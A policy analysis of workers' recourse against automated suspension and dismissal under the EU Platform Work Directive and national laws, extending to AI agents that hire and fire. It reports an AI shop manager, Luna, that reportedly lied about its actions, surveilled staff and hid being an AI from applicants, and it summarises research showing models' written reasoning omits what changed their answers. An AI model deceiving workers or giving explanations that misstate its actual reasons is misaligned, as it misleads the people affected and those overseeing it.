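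### A suspension in March 2027

The courier's company suspended her for being late on 14 of 120 deliveries, although restaurants had caused five of the delays. Suppose she works in a country that has copied the Directive word for word, and that an employee acts on the software's flag on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The company suspends her and sends written reasons | The day the suspension takes effect, at the latest |
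| Wednesday 3 March | She discusses the case with the company's contact person | "Without undue delay" |
| Friday 5 March | She asks for a review | None for asking |
| Monday 15 March | Last day to correct the decision, if it infringed her rights | Two weeks from the decision |
| Friday 19 March | Last day for a written reply to her request | Two weeks from the request |

The contact person must be competent to discuss the facts and reasons with the worker, but need not have the power to reopen her account. The reply to her request for review must be precise and substantiated, so an automatic message about "our guidelines" should not meet the requirement. This process is much faster than a hearing at Australia's tribunal or an appeal in Washington State, though the company still judges its own decision.

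The last two deadlines conflict. If the company takes the full two weeks to reply, the deadline for correcting the decision will have passed four days before it replies. If she had waited until 16 March to ask for a review, the correction deadline would have passed before the review began. National legislators or courts will have to resolve this conflict.

The directive doesn't require the company to let her keep working or to pay her in the meantime. If she normally earns €80 a day, five days a week, and the company restores her account at the end of 19 March, she has lost €1,200. The review article requires compensation only when the company can't rectify the decision. The company could argue that reopening the account rectified it, leaving her to claim the €1,200 under a separate right to redress. A Seattle courier accused of the same thing would normally have kept working through a 14-day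 notice period.

Some evidence suggests that many suspended workers have done nothing wrong. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The figures are self-reported, and European platforms may make fewer mistakes, but even a much lower rate would leave many innocent people waiting without pay.

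Her evidence may also arrive too late. The Directive gives her the right to take her work data, including her ratings, elsewhere, and the platform must provide free tools for this. But the GDPR normally gives a company a month to answer a data request. Unless the tool is quick, she could ask for the restaurant time stamps on 1 March and receive them on 1 April, after the company has rejected her case.

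The "Human review" article doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who suspended her, or specify what the reviewer must check. It also requires the company to correct a decision only if the decision "infringes the rights" of the worker. If her contract allows suspension whenever the software records more than 10% of deliveries as late, the company may reply that the software recorded 11.7%. She could argue that the GDPR requires accurate data and that she isn't responsible for the restaurants' delays, but she would need a lawyer or a union to make that argument well.

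If she does win, the Directive goes further than most remedies in earlier cases, because the company must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future. Here, that means it must stop counting restaurant delays against couriers.

Complaints about violence or harassment follow the same timetable. A person can suspend the driver at once, which protects passengers, but the written reasons are still due that day, before anyone has investigated. The article has no specific rule on how much a platform may leave out of those reasons to protect the complainant's identity.

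### When the company refuses

The courier can then turn to an outside body. Member states must provide timely and impartial dispute resolution, but only for infringements of the rights in the Directive. National law largely determines whether a court can also decide that her suspension was unjustified. If she is an employee, the ordinary rules on dismissal also apply, and in some countries these may give her more protection.

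The Directive makes such cases easier to bring. Unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest can act for workers. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, even if it is confidential, while protecting it from wider publication. This addresses the trade secrets argument Uber made in Amsterdam. If a worker presents facts suggesting that the platform removed her for using her rights, the platform has to prove it had another reason.

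Data protection authorities enforce the chapter's data protection rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the money would go to the state, as in the Dutch case against Uber.

### Rights for the self-employed

The directive's limits on data, information duties, human oversight requirements, and rights to an explanation and review all cover "persons performing platform work", including those who are genuinely self-employed. California's SB 947 protects only employees.

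The wider coverage matters because disputes about employment status can take years. Simet and Bacciarelli cite the European Commission's estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as independent contractors. Without that coverage, a suspended courier would have to prove that she was an employee before she could ask why she had lost her account, and a courier who prefers to be self-employed would have no right to ask.

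The self-employed lack some protections. Platforms' duties to assess health and safety risks, and to consult representatives before introducing a system, cover only employees. A platform whose couriers are all genuinely self-employed may therefore not have to consult anyone.

The rights to an explanation and review also don't cover "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces. These are broadly people who offer goods or services to consumers through an intermediary as part of their own business. That regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints, but small intermediaries don't have to run a complaints system. A self-employed tutor who finds clients through a website might count as a business user and so lack the directive's rights to an explanation and review. Uber drivers probably don't count as business users, because the EU Court of Justice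 ruled in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service and doesn't just connect drivers with passengers.

### Who met the deadline

Only four of the 27 member states had adopted the necessary laws by 2 December 2026, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) summarises in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. The table combines that count with reports on individual countries.

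| Position at the deadline | Member states |
|---|---|
| Laws adopted | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Some of the requirements already in national law | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Malta, Sweden |
| Bill before parliament | Finland |
| Legislation in preparation, delay announced | France |
| No published draft | Eight states, including Germany and Denmark |

The last two rows come from Simet and Bacciarelli. Finland's government submitted its bill on 5 November, according to Tiedonantaja's *PAM tiukkana esityksestä alustatyölaiksi* (2026). Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026) reports that the remaining states, including Poland, had also missed the deadline.

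Lithuania's parliament passed its law on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*). But according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*, the changes start in January, so Lithuanian couriers couldn't yet use them on deadline day. The law requires proper human oversight of automated decisions, and the chair of the parliament's human rights committee said it went slightly beyond the EU minimum.

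Estonia's law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). Courts and labour dispute committees decide whether someone is an employee. While the law was still a bill, the ride-hailing company Bolt expected it to change little, and the ministry responsible didn't expect much effect on platforms' business models (ERR's *Bolt*). But the ministry's forecast was about employment contracts, and a platform could keep its business model and still have to answer thousands of requests for review.

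Slovakia has focused partly on supervision. Platforms there must register with the national labour inspectorate and report how many people work for them, what they earn and how long they work, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). Inspectors could use this data to find platforms worth investigating before any courier complains.

Germany has an additional problem because subcontractors employ some of its food couriers. The Directive already entitles subcontractors' workers to the same protection as people who work directly for a platform, but a courier may struggle to get a suspension reviewed if his employer says that the app suspended him and the app's owner says he isn't its worker. The Bundesrat, the upper house, has urged the government to present a bill and suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. *Employees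 without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports such a requirement.

A courier in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law generally can't enforce it against a platform, because directives bind states, not private companies. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where they can, and the GDPR still applies. The EU Court of Justice can fine governments for delay, but the process is slow. Simet and Bacciarelli cite the €34 million it ordered Germany to pay in 2025 over a whistle-blower directive whose deadline had passed in 2021.

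Unions also fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protection, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The Directive forbids member states from using it to justify lowering the protection platform workers already have.

### Employees outside platform work

The Directive doesn't cover conventional employment, so it wouldn't help the warehouse picker with unexplained idle time or Dana, the student who lost her evening shifts. Some national laws do cover such workers. In Spain, for example, any employer that uses algorithms in decisions about staff can be required to tell workers about them, according to Parekh and Bell in *EU Platform Work Directive*, a briefing from the employers' law firm Littler.

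The EU's AI Act treats many workplace systems as high-risk, including those used to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitor and evaluate performance. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. Someone seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't add a right to have the employer review or reverse the decision.

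These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. Simple rule-based software may fall outside the Act altogether.

In December 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workers generally. It wanted employers to inform and consult workers about these systems, and people rather than software to decide matters such as hiring, dismissal and pay. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which alone can formally propose such a law.

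The Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act. One of its main chapters concerns the use of AI and algorithms to manage staff, according to money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026). The act is also expected to cover telework and the right to disconnect after hours. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission executive vice-president responsible for it, hoped for adoption in early December 2026, but there was no sign of a published proposal by 5 December. Once published, the proposal would still need approval from Parliament and the Council, and would then probably take years to reach national law.

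Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. That responsibility would help a dismissed employee whose manager says that only the vendor understands the score. An employer that can't get an explanation from its vendor would have a good reason not to rely on the score.

### Consultation and bargaining before a system starts

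The rights the courier used in March all apply after a decision, whereas consultation lets workers object to a rule before it has harmed anyone. The directive requires platforms to inform and consult their employees' representatives about plans to introduce or substantially change an automated system. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

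Suppose a delivery company plans to suspend any courier who is late on more than one delivery in ten. The representatives' expert asks it to test the rule on last month's records first. In this invented example, the rule would have suspended 60 of 1,000 couriers, 25 of whom would have stayed under the limit if restaurant delays didn't count. Excluding those delays from the definition of lateness then prevents 25 wrongful suspensions a month, without anyone having to appeal. The Directive gives representatives no explicit right to such a test, but an expert could reasonably ask for one.

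The company must discuss its plans during consultation but can then launch the system unchanged. Aloisi and De Stefano object that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, so they prefer collective bargaining, where a deal requires the union's agreement. German works councils, which employees elect, have a similar power over technology that monitors staff, because an employer generally needs the council's consent or a ruling from a conciliation board to introduce it.

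Couriers may not be able to use that power. Parekh and Bell report that in January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app isn't an "establishment" that can have its own works council. In Ireland, many companies don't recognise unions at all. Where workers have no representatives, the Directive lets a platform inform the workers directly in writing, and Littler's Irish partner expects many businesses to do this. A courier notified of the new lateness rule this way would have nobody to negotiate a change.

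Some evidence suggests that companies can involve workers without losing efficiency gains. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the technology's productivity gains and improved job quality. This is encouraging, but three firms is a very small sample, and German employers are more used than most to negotiating over technology. A platform might find it harder to get useful advice from couriers who rarely meet and often leave within months.

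Platforms have practical objections too. Parekh and Bell call the consultation duties onerous, partly because worker representation differs so much between countries. Platforms also change their software often, and a dispute over whether a change is "substantial" could delay a fix that couriers want. Customers are not consulted, and workers' representatives may favour long-serving couriers over new ones, or accept a strict lateness rule in return for higher pay.

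A Quality Jobs Act would extend some of these burdens to ordinary employers. They can fairly point out that the GDPR and health and safety law already apply, and that the AI Act's main employment rules haven't taken effect yet. Aloisi and De Stefano answer that none of the existing laws covers every tool in conventional workplaces. Both arguments have merit, which favours a law limited to serious decisions over one that covers every program. A law covering only dismissal, discipline and pay would spare a small shop with an electronic rota most of the paperwork, but Dana would still have no way to contest losing her shifts.

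## AI agents that allocate work, and the recourse they call for

The Platform Work Directive requires disclosure of a system's main parameters. This suits software that applies a lateness threshold or a weighted score, but it suits an AI agent less well because an agent may judge each case from scratch. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, messages or payments. In 2026 a few companies let agents hire, schedule and assess people, mostly as experiments.

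### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026, the AI research startup Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and prints. The company put an agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It set the shop's prices and hours, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, and didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists hiring and scheduling among the things Luna controls.

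The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, adds that Luna surveilled employees and lied about what it had done in the shop.

In August, Andon Labs dismissed an employee on Luna's recommendation after the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) recounts that Luna lost track of the handbook and kept excusing the lateness. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning. It agreed to dismissal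 only after a staff member told it about earlier warnings and prompted it further, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone at the shop and could have refused the dismissal. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said it would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical, which is narrower than correcting any mistaken decision. The review was also not independent, because the company's staff had steered Luna towards the dismissal. However, nothing suggests that the count of 17 late arrivals was wrong, and Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

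The shop is partly a publicity exercise. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls it a stunt that may still foreshadow what ordinary businesses do. The firing was real, since a co-worker confirmed it to Pirate Wires, and other workers told reporters that having an AI manager was "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs also runs a café whose lead agent posted job listings, screened CVs, held phone interviews and made offers by itself. These experiments show that an agent can carry out most of a manager's tasks, but they are weak evidence of how agents would treat workers at a company without researchers watching.

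### Marketplaces and managers' chatbots

RentAHuman, an online marketplace launched on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle* reports that the agent finds a worker, sets the task and checks that the work is complete before releasing payment. A worker who photographs a delivered parcel but is not paid would need to contest the agent's check.

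She has no obvious party to contest it with. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the hiring party, an AI agent, as a person. She could pursue whoever runs the agent, if she can find out who that is, or complain to the platform, RentAHuman. Its startup investor, Y Combinator, lists a team of three. The platform claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, and if 1% of them had one dispute a year, those three people would receive about 150 a week.

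The site probably has much less work than the sign-ups suggest. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the platform was claiming more than 70,000 workers. A $40 parcel pickup had attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had done it. The company now says it has live deployments, including an AI-managed laundromat.

Human managers who consult a chatbot are likely to affect far more workers than AI agents that allocate work. Gilman (2025) reported that some managers were asking AI whether to dismiss people, and quoted a warning that companies without training and clear guidelines risk unfair decisions. A manager can overrule the chatbot, but if he presents its advice as his own judgment, the employee won't know there is any AI output to contest. From July 2027, California's notice rule will apply if the manager relied primarily on the software,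 but he may be the only person who knows whether he did.

### Reasons that did not produce the decision

When a courier asks an AI agent why it suspended her, the explanation it writes may leave out what actually influenced the decision. If she had been suspended under a lateness rule, she could check how many times she was late.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether AI models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the test didn't involve personnel decisions, so the percentages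 may not apply to an agent like Luna. The experiment does show that a model can write fluent reasoning that omits what changed its answer.

Some explanations are believable because they are unflattering. Luna said it hadn't mentioned in its job adverts that an AI ran the shop because this would "likely deter good applicants". A worker can judge whether such a reason is plausible but can't tell if it is the real one. Human managers hide their reasons too, so courts check what they say against emails and past decisions, and an agent's explanation needs to be checked in the same way.

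### A different answer on another run

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may give the same employee a warning on one run and a dismissal on the next. Turning the randomness down doesn't fully solve this. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have produced identical answers. Accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15% between runs.

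The choice of model also matters. When Andon Labs replayed the lateness case with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same conclusion as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. An employer could therefore become stricter by upgrading its software, even if its policy stayed the same.

Even establishing which model made a decision can be difficult. The Star reports that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8, whereas The Next Web gives Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows a third model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the shop's screen by December. The dismissed employee therefore could not learn much about the August decision by questioning the shop's current manager.

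An employer could run each case 50 times and follow the majority. That would make decisions more consistent, but a majority of runs can repeat the same mistake.

### Testing a decision by changing one fact

Rerunning a case can also show what influenced the decision. In an invented example, an agent that manages a warehouse dismisses a picker for being late on six of 20 shifts. She had complained about safety a month earlier and suspects this counted against her. An investigator obtains a copy of the agent's full input, runs the case 200 times, and then another 200 times with only the complaint removed.

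| File given to the agent | Dismissal | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 runs (60%) | 80 runs (40%) |
| Complaint removed | 70 runs (35%) | 130 runs (65%) |

The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With ten runs of each version, the margin would exceed 40 points. A single rerun would be almost useless, because even if the complaint had no influence, one rerun without it would turn the dismissal into a warning 40% of the time.

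The result still doesn't establish that the agent dismissed this picker because of her complaint, since the agent would have dismissed her in 35% of runs anyway. The test shows that at least 25 of every 60 dismissals (42%) depended on the complaint. The true share could be higher, but a court applying a more-likely-than-not standard would need further evidence. The test could be enough where the law shifts the burden of proof, as the Platform Work Directive does in cases of suspected retaliation.

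Rerunning the decision also does not check the facts. If a broken badge reader recorded her as late, all 400 runs contain the same error. The second file may still contain traces of the complaint, such as a colleague's message about it, which would make the complaint's influence look too small. The test also needs the original model, instructions and memory, because otherwise it examines a different decision-maker.

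The events at Andon Market resemble an uncontrolled test of this kind. Luna moved from a warning to a dismissal after learning of the earlier warnings, but staff had also urged it to reconsider, so we can't tell which changed its decision. Another complaint about the shop is that Luna paid female employees less, according to the headline of an earlier report that Barmann links to. The wages of three employees can't show why, but rerunning each job offer with only the applicant's name and sex changed might.

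### No fixed rule, and a better-informed agent

Luna at least had a written rule about lateness, even though it forgot the rule. An agent whose only instruction is to make a profit may have no such rule. The employer could disclose the instruction and the data the agent uses, but an employee still wouldn't know how many late arrivals would get her fired.

The employer could instead publish how the agent handles standard cases. For example, it might report that an employee late on three shifts out of 20 gets a warning in 96 runs out of 100. Staff would learn more from this than from a list of data sources, although real cases rarely match the standard ones. The employer could also make the agent follow a written policy. A written policy is easier to contest, but following one gives up some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful. A rigid policy can also be unfair, as Uber Eats' rating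 threshold was to the courier Umair Ayyub in Australia.

Review is also harder when the agent has read far more than the reviewer can. Luna works through security cameras, email and a phone line. Suppose an agent in a larger firm recommends a dismissal because of a pattern across 3,000 messages. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each would need almost 17 hours, so she will probably read the agent's summary instead. If she then accepts the recommendation, her review adds nothing, but if she overrides it on instinct, she may make the decision worse, as most judges did when they overrode an algorithm in bail cases.

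She could ask the agent for the ten most important messages, then read those and a random selection of the rest. The random ones give her some chance of noticing if the ten are unrepresentative. A person may also know things the agent doesn't, however much it has read. At Andon Market, it was the humans who remembered the handbook and the warnings.

### Claims written with AI

Workers can also use AI, which affects the bodies that hear their cases. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports that Australia's workplace tribunal received 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April 2026, 36 fewer than in the whole previous financial year. The tribunal expected its workload to have risen by more than 70% in three years.

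The statement says that generative AI has had a "significant impact", but doesn't estimate how many claims AI caused. It also mentions budget limits and a growing number of people who represent themselves. Early results from research the tribunal commissioned indicate that a "significant proportion" of applicants use AI, but many of them might have applied without it and written a worse application.

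AI makes it much easier for a worker without a union or a lawyer to find the right form and set out an argument. A good AI assistant might have found some of the points that won Ayyub his case. But AI can also mislead a worker, as it did the driver Anwar in the Federal Court. Employers then have to answer hopeless claims, and workers with strong claims wait longer.

The Fair Work Commission is responding partly with its own AI. It is developing a tool that checks workplace agreements for possible problems, and is considering a voice agent for its helpline. It says the checking tool will not replace its members' decisions. It is also testing a process in which staff contact both sides within about 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response. Early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way.

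### AI as the first reviewer of appeals

A company that receives thousands of AI-written appeals will be tempted to have an AI read them first. The AI would answer within minutes and could check every time stamp in a courier's file, whereas a support agent has three minutes to glance at a score.

There is some evidence that AI models apply rules accurately. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a legal problem that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in about half of their decisions. But the experiment supplied the facts, whereas appeals against deactivation often depend on disputed facts, such as whether a driver threatened a passenger, and skill with legal rules doesn't settle those disputes.

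An AI reviewer that is accurate overall can still miss a system's errors if it makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the reviewer from another vendor may therefore help less than expected.

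Suppose 1,000 workers appeal an AI system's decisions, and 100 of those decisions were wrong. A second AI that reviews the appeals and is right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it misses ten of the wrong decisions and corrects the other 90. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first system, it might miss 60 and correct only 40. The company could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy in both cases.

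Wikipedia has long used software that overrules people. Its bot ClueBot reversed edits it classified as vandalism, and was catching about 70% of vandalism when the site debated its approval. After contributors objected to some of its decisions, developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge it, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2026), whose researchers studied the debates. The example is encouraging, but a month's lost rent is harder for a worker to recover than a deleted edit, which anyone can restore in seconds.

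One possible compromise is to let the AI grant appeals but not reject them. It could reopen a courier's account at once if the records prove that restaurants caused her delays, and pass every other case to a person. Companies would save less than with full automation, and they would attract people who are good at persuading machines. In an earlier Andon Labs experiment at Anthropic, employees talked a shopkeeping agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and a fraudster could try the same with an appeal. Letting the AI correct only certain kinds of errors without human review, such as contradictions between time stamps, would reduce this risk.

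### A proposed deactivation notice

Even a good reviewer can do little for a worker who doesn't know what they have to respond to. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 others, including platform executives, researchers and union representatives. The workers considered chatbot-only complaint systems unfair and wanted a person to take over within a set time.

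The study proposes a "Deactivation Card", an app screen that names the exact policy, shows time-stamped evidence with sensitive details blurred, and includes an appeal button. A tracker then shows the worker who is handling the case and when to expect a decision. In the sample card, the platform suspends a worker for 72 hours because a selfie at 14:22 did not match the account. The worker has 48 hours to appeal, and the platform takes 24 to 72 hours to decide.

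This is far more useful than a message about "our guidelines", and a platform could build it cheaply. But the sample deadlines don't protect much income. If the worker appeals at once and the review takes 72 hours, the answer arrives just as the suspension ends. The card describes earnings as unaffected, which can only refer to money already earned, since the worker can't take orders. Kumar and Narayanan present the card as a design and have not tested whether it makes appeals faster or more likely to succeed.

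### Six requirements for recourse

The problems above and in the earlier cases suggest six requirements for decisions that cause a worker to lose pay or a job. Some are already in force for simpler software, while others are only proposals.

| Requirement | How far it has been tried |
|---|---|
| A record fixed at the time of decision | Seattle makes delivery companies send couriers the records they relied on; preserving an agent's full state is a proposal |
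| Evidence from outside the system | Research on bail decisions and on people working with AI supports it; California dropped it from its bill |
| A reviewer able to reverse the decision | In use in Australia and Washington State, where drivers have got their accounts back |
| Interim protection with a safety exception | In use in Seattle; its effects are unmeasured |
| Correction for everyone affected | Part of the Platform Work Directive, which is too new to have results |
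| Audits of cases nobody appealed | A proposal, though Italian inspectors have searched a platform's records for unreported errors |

The record should contain what the agent saw, its instructions, its memory, the model version and its output. The employer would have to store it before the worker complains, because memories and models change, as they did at Andon Market. Storing text is cheap, but keeping an old model running is expensive, and an employer that rents a model can't stop the vendor from retiring it. Privacy is the most serious objection, since a complete record may include colleagues' messages and hours of camera footage. As with Amazon's scanner data, employers could limit the intrusion by keeping full records only for penalties that workers can still challenge.

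The reviewer needs evidence from outside the agent's file, because rereading the file or rerunning the agent on it repeats any error it contains. The reviewer should at least ask the worker and someone else who was there. This takes hours instead of minutes, and in a shop run by an agent there may be no human supervisor to ask. The reviewer will also reinstate some people who deserved the penalty, which matters more when the offense was violence than when it was lateness.

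A reviewer who can only send comments to the agent gives the worker no remedy. The reviewer needs the authority to restore the job and the pay, including when a decision is lawful but wrong. Employers would have to pay for trained reviewers and not punish them for disagreeing with the software. Employers can reasonably object that people often make good recommendations worse by changing them. One safeguard is to require reviewers who reverse a decision to name the fact or reason that the agent missed. This discourages reversals on instinct but still allows for mercy.

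Interim protection matters because a worker who can't pay the rent may give up before the review ends. Suppose 1,000 workers challenge their dismissals, each earns $100 a day, and a review takes ten working days. Paying all of them during the review costs $1 million. If 200 win, the employer would have owed them $200,000 in back pay anyway, so the extra cost is $800,000. Employers will object that this rewards hopeless challenges, which AI has made easier to write. But they could halve the cost by finishing reviews in five days, so they would also have a reason to decide quickly. In safety cases, the company could keep the worker away from customers while continuing to pay. It should have to justify treating a dispute as a safety case to someone outside the company, or it may classify ordinary disputes that way.

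When a reviewer finds an error that could affect other workers, the employer should look for those workers instead of waiting for each to appeal. This means recalculating the scores if the system uses a fixed rule, or rerunning stored cases with the corrected facts if it uses an agent, which is possible only if the records exist. The work could be expensive. A dismissed worker's job may also have been filled by then, so the employer may have to offer compensation instead of reinstatement. Corrections can also hurt people. The loss of Luna's handbook helped the employee who was always late, and restoring it could have exposed other staff to penalties for lateness Luna had already forgiven. A fair employer would correct past errors only where they harmed workers, and apply the policy strictly only from then on.

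Audits are needed because many workers never appeal. Suppose an employer imposes 10,000 penalties in a year and workers contest 300 of them. An outside auditor investigates a random 400 of the other 9,700 and finds that 32, or 8%, were wrong. At that rate, about 780 of the uncontested penalties were wrong, though allowing for chance the number is probably between 520 and 1,030. At two hours a case, the audit takes 800 hours. Drivers' pooled pay records have exposed patterns in a similar way, but an auditor can also examine the cases of workers who never volunteered their data.

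The auditor might be no better at judging cases than the agent, so the sample needs evidence from outside the system. A harder problem is that an honest audit identifies people who could sue the employer, so few employers will volunteer. Legislators could make audits compulsory and reduce the penalties for errors that employers find and correct themselves.
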